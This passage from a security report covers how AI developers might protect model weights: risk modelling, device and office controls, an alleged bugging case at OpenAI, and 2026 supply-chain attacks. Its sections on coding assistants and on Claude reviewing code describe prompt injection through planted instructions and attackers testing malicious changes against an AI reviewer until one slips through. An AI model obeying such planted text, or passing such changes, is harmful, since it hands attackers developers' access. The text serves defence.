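A score formed this way measures how widely the experts agree that an attack is feasible, not how likely it is to succeed. If all 20 experts think an attack has a 55% chance of success, and each therefore calls it feasible, it scores 5. On the 2024 scale the same attack would score 3, so comparisons between the two sets of ratings need care. Readers also can't check the newer ratings vector by vector, because the appendix that the 2026 report cites for the full scores deals with compartmentalisation and contains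 no scores.

The experts in RAND's report considered several vectors feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs: exposed credentials, wrong settings, social engineering, former employees and compromised software suppliers. RAND attributes this mainly to defenders' human and process failures, which take little skill to exploit. The experts were most concerned about human intelligence, including staff who unknowingly give away secrets in conversation.

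The rating for software supply chains is much higher than in 2024, when attacks through code in the codebase scored only 1 for amateurs and 2 for OC2. RAND points to open-source software, which most AI development depends on and attackers can exploit cheaply. Changes in the asset and scoring method may also have raised the rating, so these attacks may not have become easier in two years. Compromising hardware suppliers still looked much harder for the two weakest classes of attacker.

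### Calculating the chance of a complete path

RAND's scores apply to one vector at a time, but a thief needs a whole path. To calculate the chance of a path, an analyst needs rules for combining steps. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, use three such rules in their models of ransomware, espionage and other attacks:

- **AND:** the attacker must succeed at every step.
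- **OR:** one success is enough, and the attacker can try every option.
- **CHOICE:** one success is enough, but the attacker can try only one option.

Anthropic's six vectors fit this scheme well. The four entry routes form an OR, and an AND joins entry, movement and exit.

The following percentages are invented for illustration. In a given year, attackers have a 5% chance of getting in through employee devices, 10% through the supply chain, 2% through a physical attack and 8% through cloud services. Once inside, they have a 20% chance of reaching the weights and, if they do, a 30% chance of getting a complete copy out.

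The easiest way to find the chance of at least one entry is to calculate the chance that all four routes fail, and subtract it from 1:

1 − (0.95 × 0.90 × 0.98 × 0.92) = 0.229, or 22.9%

Simply adding the four chances would give 25%, which is too high because it double-counts years in which more than one route succeeds. Multiplying by the other two stages gives the chance of theft:

0.229 × 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.014, or about 1.4%

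The developer can now compare closing the supply chain route completely, which no real control would achieve, with halving the attackers' chance of getting the weights out.

| Change | Chance of some entry | Chance of theft |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.9% | About 1.4% |
| Close the supply chain route | 14.3% | About 0.9% |
| Halve the exit chance to 15% | 22.9% | About 0.7% |

Halving the exit chance helps more than closing the supply chain route, because every path in this example goes through the exit, and closing the supply chain leaves three other entry routes open. To get the same benefit from entry controls alone, the developer would have to close the supply chain route and either employee devices or cloud services.

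The result also depends on whether the attacker can try every route. Under the CHOICE rule, an attacker who can try only one route picks the supply chain and has a 0.6% chance of theft. If the developer closes that route, the attacker switches to cloud services and still has about a 0.5% chance. Closing the best route therefore removes only a fifth of the risk, compared with more than a third when the attacker can try every route.

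### Why the total is unreliable

The 1.4% looks precise, but small changes in the assumptions can multiply it several times over.

The calculation gives an intruder a 20% chance of reaching the weights, as if it had only one attempt, but intruders retry. If each attempt has a 20% chance and the intruder stays hidden long enough to make five, the chance of reaching the weights rises to 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%, assuming the attempts are independent. The chance of theft rises to about 4.6%. RAND says that most of the advanced groups behind long-running intrusions go undiscovered for years, so five attempts isn't a high estimate. An estimate drawn from a single test usually leaves out retries, though an estimate for a whole year should already include them.

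Another problem is that success at one stage is often linked to success at the next, because an attacker skilled enough to get in is more likely to be able to move around and get out. In the next example, also illustrative, a skilled attacker targets the company in one year out of five and a weaker one in the other four.

| Attacker | Share of years | Entry | Movement | Exit | Theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
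| Skilled | 20% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 21% |
| Weaker | 80% | 16% | 10% | 20% | 0.3% |
| Average | | 23% | 20% | 30% | 4.5% |

The average chances for the three stages are almost the same as before, but the chance of theft is more than three times as high, and nearly all of it comes from the skilled attacker. Multiplying the averages gives only 1.4% because it treats the attackers who get in as no better than average at the later stages.

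Links between stages can also lower the risk. A clumsy entry may set off an alarm, and the security team may then watch the exits more closely.

Many security researchers use attack graphs, which map how one compromise makes another possible. *Cyclic Bayesian Attack Graphs* (2020) points out that multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives an exact answer only if the graph has no loops. Real networks have many loops, since an intruder who moves from a laptop to a server can often use the server to reach more laptops. *FASHION* (2019), which describes a method for securing virtual networks, treats the steps as independent even though paths often overlap, because accounting for the overlap makes the problem much harder.

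*Efficient Attack Graph Analysis through Approximate Inference* (2016) favours Bayesian models, in which the probability of each step depends on the steps before it. These models can represent the difference between skilled and weaker attackers, but someone has to estimate each of those probabilities. Murray and colleagues decided against building detailed attack trees partly because they thought the number of expert estimates required might be unmanageable. They also thought that data on any specific network would be sparse, and worried that one network couldn't represent all the others. A developer studying its own network doesn't have the last problem but still has the first two.

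### Where the numbers come from

The input numbers are mostly guesses. Murray and colleagues found that there is little data on how often each attack step succeeds for a given kind of attacker and defender. Attackers publish little and tend to mention only their successes. Reports from victims have the same gaps as the public record on weight theft.

RAND's published scores are unsuitable for estimating a path's chance of success because they assume a company with only basic protection, and because each one already allows for the attacks needed beforehand. Multiplying them along a path would count those earlier attacks twice. Each score also covers a wide range, so three steps that each score 2 could have a combined chance anywhere from 0.8% to 6.4%.

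The Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a widely used rating for software flaws, has a different limitation. It rates a flaw's own characteristics and largely ignores how likely anyone is to exploit the flaw in a particular environment, according to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025).

Automation may help with some of this. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) notes that models built by hand scale poorly and inherit the assumptions of the expert who built them. It describes Malcoda, a system that uses data from security products already running on a network to calculate a risk for each machine and flaw. In a virtual company network, Malcoda's probabilities tracked the alerts from an intrusion detection system. This result is encouraging, but it is little evidence about attacks that raise no alert, which are the ones a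 developer most needs to know about.

Estimates also go out of date. In seven of the nine scenarios Murray and colleagues modelled, 2025 AI systems increased the total risk. AI helped attackers most with getting in, running malicious code and causing the final damage. The researchers advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions.

### Ranking controls and finding shared stages

Murray and colleagues still think numbers are worth publishing, because experts can then see exactly where they disagree. Two engineers who both call supply chain risk "medium" may find that one means 3% and the other 30%.

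A ranking of controls can also be reliable when the estimate of total risk isn't. In the first example, halving the exit chance is better than closing the supply chain route unless that route's yearly chance is above about 17%, so the developer doesn't need to know whether the true figure is 6% or 12%. But if the experts' estimates range from 5% to 30%, the ranking is uncertain, and the developer knows which number to investigate. The developer should also compare costs, because a cheap control that removes a third of the risk may be a better first purchase than an expensive one that removes half.

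The case for protecting a shared stage doesn't depend on exact numbers either. If every path goes through the exit, halving the chance of getting out halves the chance of theft, whatever the other percentages are. This also holds in the example with skilled and weaker attackers, if the control works equally well against both. A control that stops only the weaker attackers would make almost no difference in that example.

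The developer therefore has to check that every path goes through the shared stage. In the example, an egress limit covers every theft over the network from the secure environment, but not a thief who carries out a storage device. It also doesn't cover a copy of the weights that a research team left on a less secure server, which RAND lists as a separate vector. Model extraction avoids the internal network. A team can find these exceptions without estimating probabilities, by drawing the paths and looking for any that bypass the control.

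## Employee devices, offices and pressure on staff

Two of Anthropic's four entry vectors, employee devices and physical attacks, involve staff and their workplaces. Either one can give an attacker some of an employee's access, and the company's other systems then treat the attacker as that employee.

### Malware, phishing and stolen laptops

If an employee opens an infected file or installs a doctored tool, the malware inside lets an attacker do most of what the employee can do on that machine, including reading files and copying saved passwords. Often the most useful thing on a developer's laptop is a login that is already open. After someone signs in, a website gives the browser a session token, a long random string that the browser sends with every request so the user doesn't have to sign in again. Anyone who copies the token can usually use the account until the token expires.

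Phishing doesn't require the attacker to install anything on the victim's machine. The attacker sends a link to an imitation of the company's login page and waits for someone to type in a password. A one-time code from a phone helps less than people expect, because the attacker can collect the code through the same page and pass it to the real site within seconds.

Disk encryption makes the files on a stolen laptop unreadable without the key if the laptop is switched off, but a thief who snatches it while someone is working gets an unlocked machine with open sessions. The company can send a command to erase the laptop, but it has to be online to receive the command. Cancelling the laptop's sessions on the company's own servers works straight away, even if the laptop is offline.

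Work laptops that former employees keep are a similar problem. Fortune (2026) reports that Apple, in a lawsuit against OpenAI, alleges that a former employee failed to return a work computer and found that a previously unknown login flaw let him back into Apple's network. OpenAI disputes Apple's account, according to Channel Insider's *OpenAI Releases Records Disputing Apple’s Trade-Secret Account*.

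An employee's own devices can matter as much as the company's. In a 2025 lawsuit, xAI alleges that a researcher copied trade secrets onto his personal devices in late July, three days before he resigned to take a job at OpenAI. According to Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says*, the complaint does not name OpenAI as a defendant or allege that he ever worked there. xAI says it discovered the copying on 11 August, about two weeks after he resigned, during a routine review of security software logs.

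### How the device controls work and what they miss

Allowlisting lets a program run only if the company has approved it, whereas traditional antivirus software looks for programs known to be harmful. When someone starts a program, the laptop either computes a fingerprint of the file or checks the publisher's digital signature, then compares the result with the approved list. Fingerprints are stricter because they change if anyone alters the file, but this means every update needs a fresh approval. Trusting a publisher's signature saves that work, but it also lets in everything the publisher signs later, including a release that someone tampered with before signing.

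Allowlisting is awkward for AI research because researchers write and run new code all day. Much of that code runs through an interpreter, a program such as Python that reads instructions from a text file and carries them out. The allowlist has to include Python, and a basic allowlist checks Python itself rather than each script. Anthropic claims only that its allowlisting and endpoint detection together block "less sophisticated malware".

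Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software monitors running programs. A sensor on each laptop records events such as programs starting, files changing and connections opening. A central service searches these records for suspicious combinations, such as a word processor that opens a command line and then contacts an unfamiliar server. The security team can then cut the laptop off from the network.

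Developers, like intruders, open command lines, contact new servers and copy large files, so their normal work can look like an intrusion. Very sensitive detection settings produce more false alarms than the security team can investigate, but a patient intruder can blend in if the settings are less sensitive. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software also misses machines that lack its sensor, and an attacker with administrator rights may be able to switch the sensor off. Staff still have to read the alerts, and in May 2025, 5.2% of Anthropic's employees worked in security and related roles, near the bottom of the 5–10% range anticipated in its standard.

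Hardware security keys deal with phishing. A key is a small device that proves who is signing in without revealing a secret that anyone could reuse. It works in four steps:

1. When an employee registers the key with a website, the key creates two linked numbers. It keeps the private one and gives the site the public one.
2. At each sign-in, the site sends a random challenge.
3. The browser adds the address of the page it is actually showing, and the key signs the challenge and the address together with the private number.
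4. The site uses the public number to check the signature, and also checks that the address is its own.

An imitation page has a different address, so any signature it obtained would be for the wrong site and the real one would reject it. An attacker therefore can't pass the signature along, as they can with a one-time code, even if the page fools the employee.

The key protects only the sign-in. Malware can still copy the session token afterwards, so Anthropic also makes sessions time out. A token that lasts twelve hours is much less useful to a thief than one that lasts a month. Attackers can also bypass the key, for instance by persuading a help desk that they are an employee who has lost theirs. Programs can't press a button on a key, so they sign in with stored credentials, like the access key behind the Cursor breach.

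With device health checks, a company's systems grant each request for access to an internal tool only if the laptop belongs to the company, is up to date, encrypts its disk and is running endpoint detection and response (EDR) software. This makes a stolen password useless on an attacker's own computer. But a company laptop can pass every check while an intruder is using it through malware. Some checks also rely on reports from the laptop's own software, which a skilled intruder may be able to falsify. Phones and contractors' machines are another weak point if the company exempts them.

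### Coding assistants with a developer's permissions

An AI coding assistant is a language model with tools for working on a developer's machine. It reads and edits the project's files, runs commands and often fetches web pages. It usually does this under the developer's account, so most company systems can't distinguish its actions from the developer's.

This weakens all four controls. The allowlist approves the assistant once, and the assistant then writes and runs code that nobody has reviewed. The assistant also searches rapidly through files and runs long strings of commands, so behaviour in the EDR records that might once have suggested an intruder becomes normal. The hardware key and the health check don't help much, because the developer has usually passed both before the assistant starts work.

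An attacker may also be able to steer the assistant without installing malware. A language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as a single stream of text, and it can't reliably separate them. In a prompt injection attack, someone plants instructions in a web page, a bug report or a code comment, hoping that the assistant will follow them. The assistant may then run a command that the developer would have refused to run for a stranger.

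Assistants also leave records of their work, and the Fireworks intruders found further credentials in such records. A company that removes passwords from its code can still have them in its assistants' logs.

One remedy is to run the assistant in a container, a sealed-off part of the machine that holds the project's code but none of the developer's other files or credentials. Giving the assistant its own account with narrower rights also lets the security team tell its actions apart from the developer's. The assistant often needs the same test servers and data as the developer, so both measures make it less useful, and staff will ask for exceptions. Isolation can also fail, as it did in OpenAI's internal tests in the summer of 2026.

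Many AI assistants ask for permission before they run a risky command. That works for the first few requests, but a developer who has approved 200 harmless ones is unlikely to read the next one closely.

### Offices, visitors and discarded disks

Someone who gets into an office can steal a laptop, read a whiteboard or leave an implant. An implant is a small device, hidden in a room or attached to equipment, that records sound, captures what people type or connects an outsider to the network. The intruder needs only a few minutes alone, and the implant can keep working after they leave.

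Anthropic lists layered office security among its controls. Usually, anyone can reach reception, staff badges open the working areas, and only a few people can open the most sensitive rooms. An intruder who follows an employee through the front door still has other doors to get through. The layers do less against people who belong in the building, such as staff, cleaners and repair workers. They also depend on doors that lock, because a rule about who may book a meeting room doesn't keep anyone out of it.

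For visitor control, the company registers guests in advance, gives them a badge that looks different from a staff badge, assigns a host to accompany them and records when they leave. The weak point is the host, who may take a phone call or let a familiar supplier walk to the kitchen alone.

Media destruction deals with disks taken out of service. Deleting a file normally removes only the entry the computer uses to find it, and the contents stay on the disk until something overwrites them. Companies therefore wipe disks with special tools, destroy the keys to encrypted ones or shred the hardware. These methods work well when they are used, but a disk that sits in a drawer, or that a technician returns to the manufacturer under warranty, may never go through any of them.

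### The recording device at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, an OpenAI team that specialises in finding surveillance equipment searched an executive conference room in San Francisco. The team found a recording device behind the television, plugged into a USB port and hidden with toilet paper, as Forlini (2026) reports in *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device*. The device was a circuit board about the size of a thumb, with a microphone and a memory card.

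The FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi national who had worked there since July 2025, on 9 October, and OpenAI dismissed him the same day. According to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), the complaint alleges that he hid an audio recorder in a meeting room on or about 28 September. He had no authority to enter the room, where meetings often covered unpublished research, product plans and dealings with government.

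Much of the evidence comes from cameras and logs. The room had no camera when the device was installed. Gioino's *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* (2026) reports that cameras elsewhere in the office showed the engineer near the room on ten days in September, but ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) puts the number at about six. According to the complaint, which does not charge his wife, he used a chatbot account linked to her to work on the device.

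About six weeks before that, he had allegedly asked OpenAI's internal productivity agent which rooms held six or more people and where outside partners usually met. No device control would have blocked those questions, because an employee was asking an approved tool about meeting rooms. Gioino asked OpenAI whether anything had alerted it to the questions before it found the device, but OpenAI had not replied by publication.

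After the discovery, OpenAI put a camera in the room, which filmed the engineer looking behind the television on 5 October. The same day, security staff searched a bag he had left in a printer room and found a second recording board. Forlini calls the engineer's return to the room a breakdown in security, since OpenAI says it restricted his access at some point between finding the device and dismissing him. That may be too harsh, because OpenAI was timing his dismissal to suit the FBI's investigation. It may not yet have restricted his access, or may have been watching to see whether he came back.

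The engineer faces one charge of intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. He pleaded not guilty on 6 November, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026). Prosecutors point to his family's one-way tickets out of the country, which they say the Saudi government originally paid for. The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles also offered to pay his full bail, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. His lawyer says the Saudi officer who rebooked the flights is a relative by marriage, and that his wife left because of a visa problem.

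The complaint does not allege spying. On 24 November a judge agreed to release the engineer on a $1 million bond and said "there is no spy story that we are talking about right now", as quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). The trial should begin in January 2027, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获准100万美元保释，将戴电子脚镣居家候审* (2026).

It is still unclear what, if anything, the device recorded. OpenAI copied the memory card, but investigators could not recover or decrypt any of the files. In November, prosecutors said they had found hundreds of audio files on the engineer's personal computer, including dozens of recordings of meetings or conversations at OpenAI throughout September. Slashdot's *Saudi National Charged In OpenAI Bugging To Be Released* (2026), which quotes a CNBC report, also reports that, according to the defence, prosecutors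 have admitted finding no new evidence of trade-secret theft or of work for Saudi Arabia.

If the device was installed on 28 September, it can't have made the earlier recordings. They could have come from another device, or from meetings the engineer attended as part of his job. Prosecutors also say that he uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential files (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*).

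OpenAI said on 13 October that it had "no indications" that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. Nothing prosecutors have reported since contradicts the part about weights. But the statement does not mention conversations in meetings, which a microphone can pick up.

### Why data limits don't stop a microphone

Recorded speech takes up very little space. An hour compressed to 16 kilobits per second, for example, fills about 7 megabytes. If a developer capped outgoing data so tightly that a 1,000-gigabyte model would take a year to copy out, the daily allowance would still be about 2.7 gigabytes, enough for some 380 hours of speech. A recorder in someone's pocket doesn't use the company's network, so the cap wouldn't affect it.

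Photographing a screen also avoids the network. In a case unrelated to AI, the Department of Justice alleges that over several months, engineers photographed hundreds of computer screens showing confidential information from Google and another company. Taking a photo doesn't copy any files, so endpoint detection and response (EDR) software has nothing unusual to record.

A model's weights can run to a trillion numbers, which in practice is too many to be overheard or photographed. Algorithmic insights can be stolen in both ways, so a developer that wants to protect them has to control who hears and sees them. It can keep phones out of the most sensitive meetings, turn screens away from windows and corridors, and share the insights with fewer people. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the highest security levels to involve isolated facilities with shielding against signals that leak from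 equipment, which would change researchers' daily work.

Regular room searches limit how long a hidden device can record. If someone plants a device on a random day and every search is thorough, monthly searches will find it after about 15 days on average, and weekly searches after three or four. OpenAI found its device after about two days, if the alleged date is right. But a search won't find a phone that leaves the room with its owner.

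### Coercion and bribery

An attacker who can't break into a system may pressure or bribe an employee who has access. The pressure might be a threat of violence, blackmail over a debt or an affair, or a warning about relatives in another country. Device controls offer little protection because an authorized employee is using their assigned laptop and a genuine security key.

The most dependable defence is to limit what one frightened person can hand over. If access to the weights needs a second person's approval, an attacker has to coerce or deceive two people. It also helps if outsiders can't easily find out who has access. Job titles on networking sites and credits on research papers often give this away, but researchers value that recognition and would resist losing it.

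An employee who receives a threat may be afraid to tell the company because they could lose their job, visa or privacy. A company can make reporting easier by naming a contact outside the person's management chain, and by promising help with safety and legal costs before it asks about blame. Intrusive monitoring may discourage reporting if staff come to see the security team as a threat. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include personnel vetting to government standards at the highest levels. Vetting can reveal debts and other weaknesses early, but it can't predict who will later be threatened.

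Anthropic's 2025 definition of insiders is narrow, so it is unclear whether the ASL-3 Security Standard covers a criminal gang that threatens an employee who can request the weights.

### Signs that a control is failing

Controls often weaken gradually through exceptions that are each reasonable, such as when a researcher needs an unapproved tool before a deadline or an executive's phone is too old to pass the health check. An attacker needs to find only one useful exception, and the number of open exceptions can grow steadily. If a company grants 12 a month and closes eight, for example, it will have 48 more open after a year.

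When Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections, it listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its unfinished work. It also wanted better figures on whether staff resolved exceptions on time. Its report does not give the number of exceptions. That number alone would tell an outsider little, because one exception for a laptop with access to the weights may matter more than 50 for laptops in the sales department.

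Other controls have their own warning signs:

| Control | Signs of trouble |
|---|---|
| Allowlisting | Exceptions with no end date; rules that approve everything in a folder or from a publisher |
| Endpoint detection | Laptops that stop sending records; alerts that analysts close without investigating; authorised test attacks that raise no alarm |
| Hardware keys | More sign-ins by backup methods; more help-desk resets; sessions that stay open for weeks |
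| Device health checks | Access from devices missing from the company's inventory; a growing group of excused phones or contractors |
| Limits on coding assistants | Developers who approve nearly every request within seconds; passwords in the assistants' records |
| Layered office security | Doors that people prop open; badge records that show someone leaving who never entered |
| Visitor control | Guest badges that never come back; visits with no recorded departure |
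| Media destruction | Disks whose serial numbers appear on the removal list but not on the destruction list |
| Reporting of threats and bribes | Years without a single report; staff who don't know whom to call |

Some of these signs are easy to misread. A fall in EDR alerts may mean fewer attacks, or that sensors have stopped working. A year with no reports of threats may mean that nobody was threatened, or that nobody trusted the company enough to say so. The security team can check the sensors by running a harmless test on a sample of laptops and counting how many raise an alert. No equivalent test exists for trust, but an anonymous survey asking staff whether they would report a threat gives some indication.

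## Software dependencies, build systems and hardware suppliers

An attacker can get into a company by tampering with something the company installs, without deceiving its staff or entering its offices. This happened to OpenAI twice in six weeks in the spring of 2026, both times through free software libraries. Both attacks belong under the supply chain vector on Anthropic's list.

### How a poisoned package reaches a build machine

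Programmers install much of their code as packages, which are bundles that other people publish in public registries. The main registries are PyPI for Python, the usual language of AI research, and npm for JavaScript. A package that a program needs is called a dependency, and most dependencies have dependencies of their own. An engineer who installs ten packages may therefore receive hundreds, most of which nobody at the company chose.

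A build machine fetches these packages automatically, perhaps many times a day, and often signs and publishes the finished program. A poisoned package usually reaches it like this:

1. An attacker gains the right to publish new versions of a popular package, for example by stealing a maintainer's password.
2. The attacker publishes a version that works normally but contains extra code.
3. The build machine requests the newest version and installs it.
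4. The extra code runs, either during installation or when a program loads the package, with all the rights of the build job.
5. The code collects passwords, keys and tokens and sends them to the attacker.

Build machines are attractive targets because they run unattended and often hold the credentials for publishing software and accessing cloud accounts.

A poisoned version of a dependency often stays online for only a few hours, so the risk depends on how often machines fetch updates. Suppose one is available for three hours. A machine that fetches the newest version once a week, at a random time, has a 3 in 168 chance of getting it, or 1.8%. If 100 machines do this independently, the chance that at least one gets it is 1 − (165/168)^100, or about 84%.

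Machine-learning teams are especially exposed. Their frameworks change quickly, and researchers often need the latest version to use a new chip or model. Prototype code tends to accept whatever version is newest. Researchers also download other organisations' models, and files in some model formats can run code when opened. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) lists compromised model repositories, compromised training infrastructure and backdoored dependencies as threats that securing an individual model can't address.

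### LiteLLM and its security scanner

LiteLLM is an open-source library that lets a program use many companies' AI models through one interface. It often holds the keys to its users' accounts with those companies. LiteLLM had over 95 million monthly downloads in March 2026, according to *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* (2026).

The attackers, known as TeamPCP, probably reached LiteLLM through Trivy, a tool that scans software for security flaws. Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026) describes how they published a poisoned version of Trivy on 19 March. They also changed 75 of the 76 tags, or version labels, that other companies' build pipelines used to fetch a Trivy component. A pipeline set to fetch an older version by its label could therefore receive the poisoned one.

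LiteLLM ran Trivy in its pipeline. On 24 March, attackers bypassed that pipeline and uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). The malware looked for cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets. PyPI quarantined the packages after about 40 minutes.

The quick discovery owed a lot to luck. A bug made the malware start copies of itself until the machine crashed (Trend Micro, 2026). Without the bug, the attack might have gone unnoticed for much longer. Callum McMahon, who reported the attack to PyPI, used Claude to confirm that the package was malicious (Willison, 2026, *My minute-by-minute response to the LiteLLM malware attack*).

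The damage is hard to measure. OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026) reports 434,000 affected software pipelines, but it is an AI-generated summary and gives only a rough idea. LiteLLM found no malicious code in its public source repository, so customers could not have detected the attack by reading that code. Customers using its official Docker image, a ready-to-run copy of the software, were safe because that image fixes the exact version of each dependency.

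### Axios and OpenAI's signing certificate

A week later, attackers compromised Axios, a JavaScript library for sending web requests. It has over 100 million downloads a week, and 174,000 other npm packages depend on it, according to Datadog Security Labs (2026).

The attackers had spent about two weeks targeting Axios's lead maintainer. *Re: Axios Supply-Chain Attack*, a mailing-list post by Solar Designer (2026), includes the maintainer's account of the attack. The attackers posed as the founder of a real company and invited the maintainer to a convincing Slack workspace, then to a video meeting. During the meeting, the maintainer installed malware disguised as a missing update, which gave the attackers control of the computer. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Google attributes the attack to a North Korean group.

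The first malicious version appeared at 00:21 UTC on 31 March. Outsiders noticed it about 40 minutes later and posted warnings, but the attackers used the maintainer's account to delete them. Another member of the project then contacted npm, which removed the malicious versions at 03:15.

In those three hours, an automated OpenAI workflow downloaded and ran the package. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026), the workflow had access to the certificate Macs use to verify that an app comes from OpenAI. A thief could have used the certificate to pass off malware as ChatGPT or as Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

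OpenAI concluded that the malware probably did not take the certificate, partly because of the order in which the job's steps ran. It replaced the certificate anyway, hired an outside forensics firm and gave Mac users about a month to update their apps. It found no evidence that the attackers had reached user data or intellectual property. In its account, OpenAI does not say how long it took to notice that it had run the package.

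### The TanStack worm

In six minutes on 11 May, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). Reinhardt's *TanStack published its npm supply-chain postmortem* reports that an outside researcher caught them in 20 minutes.

That was fast, but the malware was a worm that looked up other packages each victim maintained and republished them with the same malware inside (TanStack, 2026). It spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the French AI developer Mistral. LiteLLM (2026) reports that it was unaffected because it contacts Mistral's service directly instead of using Mistral's package. Having fewer dependencies is therefore also a control, though it means writing and maintaining more code.

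The worm reached two employees' devices at OpenAI. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports that the attackers accessed some of the internal code repositories those employees could use and took a limited amount of credential material. The repositories also contained signing certificates, so OpenAI had to replace certificates for a second time. Another victim, the software company Grafana Labs, said that the attackers had downloaded its codebase but not altered it. A codebase stolen from an AI developer might reveal valuable algorithmic insights even if it contained no weights.

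OpenAI had already chosen controls that would have blocked the download. It began rolling them out faster after the Axios attack, but the two devices had not yet received them.

### Which link each control protects

**Dependency scanning** checks incoming packages against lists of known flaws and malware. It is good at finding outdated libraries but can easily miss a recently poisoned package. Scanners also need broad access, so a compromised scanner, such as Trivy, is itself dangerous.

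**Package verification** protects the link between the registry and the build machine. The company records a fingerprint of each approved package, and the build stops if a download doesn't match. This catches a package that someone swaps later, but not one that was already malicious when the company recorded its fingerprint.

**Signed commits** protect the company's own repository. An engineer signs each commit, or recorded change to the code, with a private key that other people don't have, so an intruder with only a stolen password can't submit changes in that engineer's name. The signature shows whose key approved the change, not whether the change is safe. Malware on the engineer's laptop may also be able to use the key.

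Required reviews mean that a second person must approve a change. If a file has named owners, that person must come from the team responsible for it and should therefore recognize a dangerous change. Anthropic requires signed commits, extra reviews for some changes and named owners for critical code in repositories that contain model weights or security infrastructure. Reviews are weaker for dependencies, because an update may appear as a single changed version number while thousands of lines change inside the package.

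Reviews also fail if one attacker controls both the account that submits a change and the account that approves it, as a second attack on LiteLLM suggests. In May 2026 the company accidentally published a file containing the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. It removed the file but never revoked the key (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*). In October an attacker used that key to begin an attack that led to the theft of three access tokens for GitHub, where LiteLLM keeps its code (Jensen and Wang, 2026, *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*). *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the attacker used stolen tokens both to push a malicious release and to approve it.

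The pipeline that LiteLLM had strengthened after the March attack built, signed and published the malware. The release stayed on PyPI for an hour and 44 minutes, based on the times in Cornelißen (2026), *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer*. The security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads, but automated systems make many downloads, so the number of victims may be much lower. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing which AI models the stolen Amazon cloud logins could reach.

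Revoking the key in May would have stopped this attack with almost no effort. Requiring the approver to touch a hardware key for each release would have made the attack much harder, because stolen tokens alone would not have been enough.

### SLSA and trustworthy builds

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a set of standards that protects the link between source code and the finished program. The build system produces a signed record, called provenance, of which source code it used and how it built the package. Customers can then reject a package that didn't come from the expected place. If customers required this record, it would help against an attacker who uploads files directly to a registry, as happened with LiteLLM in March.

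The malicious TanStack packages had valid provenance. According to the SLSA project (2026), an outside attacker proposed a change, and a badly configured workflow ran the attacker's code with TanStack's own permissions. That code left poisoned files in a storage area that the release job also used. When the release job loaded the files, the malware took the job's identity token from memory and published the packages. The provenance correctly named TanStack's repository and release workflow because the malware was running inside them.

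The SLSA project says npm's provenance meets only its Build Level 2, although some reports, including one by Borecraft (2026), described the packages as meeting Level 3. At Level 2, a hosted service runs the build and the provenance is authenticated. Level 3 also requires the service to isolate builds, so that one build can't plant files for another or reach the signing key. The project says real Level 3 isolation would have blocked the attack. It has an interest in defending its standard, but the Level 3 rules specifically forbid this kind of tampering.

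Anthropic says it uses the SLSA framework to verify signatures in its build pipeline. It doesn't say which SLSA level it meets, though the TanStack attack shows how much the level matters.

Even Level 3 establishes only that the build system faithfully turned the source code into a package, so malicious source code still produces a malicious package. Companies therefore also need ordinary monitoring. For example, both workflow runs that published the TanStack malware ended with an error, so an alert for any failed run that publishes a package could have flagged the attack within minutes.

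### Using Claude to review routine changes

Extra reviews slow engineers down. Anthropic uses Claude to help with routine reviews, especially of less sensitive files and of minor updates to changes that a person has already approved. It says its change controls work "without significantly reducing engineering velocity", but gives no figures. For example, if engineers made 1,000 of these minor updates a week and each took ten minutes to recheck, handing them all to Claude would save about 167 hours, roughly four people's working week.

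Having Claude review trivial updates may also improve security, because it can read every line, while a tired human reviewer may skip some. McMahon's use of Claude in March shows that it can recognise real malware, at least when someone already suspects a particular package.

The main new risk is that an attacker can target the changes that get the lighter check. They could get a person to approve something harmless, then add the malicious part as a "minor update". Whatever decides which updates are minor is therefore a security control and needs as much protection as the review.

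Because anyone can buy access to Claude, an attacker can also test many versions of a malicious change against it in private and submit one it misses. Anthropic's internal setup may differ from the public product, which would make this testing less reliable. Instructions hidden in the code could also mislead the reviewer through prompt injection. And if Claude wrote the change, it may overlook its own mistakes when reviewing it.

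How much a mistake by Claude in reviewing a change matters depends on whether Claude can approve the change by itself. Anthropic says only that Claude "augments" review. If a person still has to approve every change, a mistake matters less, though people may come to trust Claude's verdict and stop checking changes themselves. A sensible compromise is to let Claude raise objections to any change but never give final approval to changes in build settings, dependency lists or code that controls access to weights.

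### Working backwards from the Axios attack

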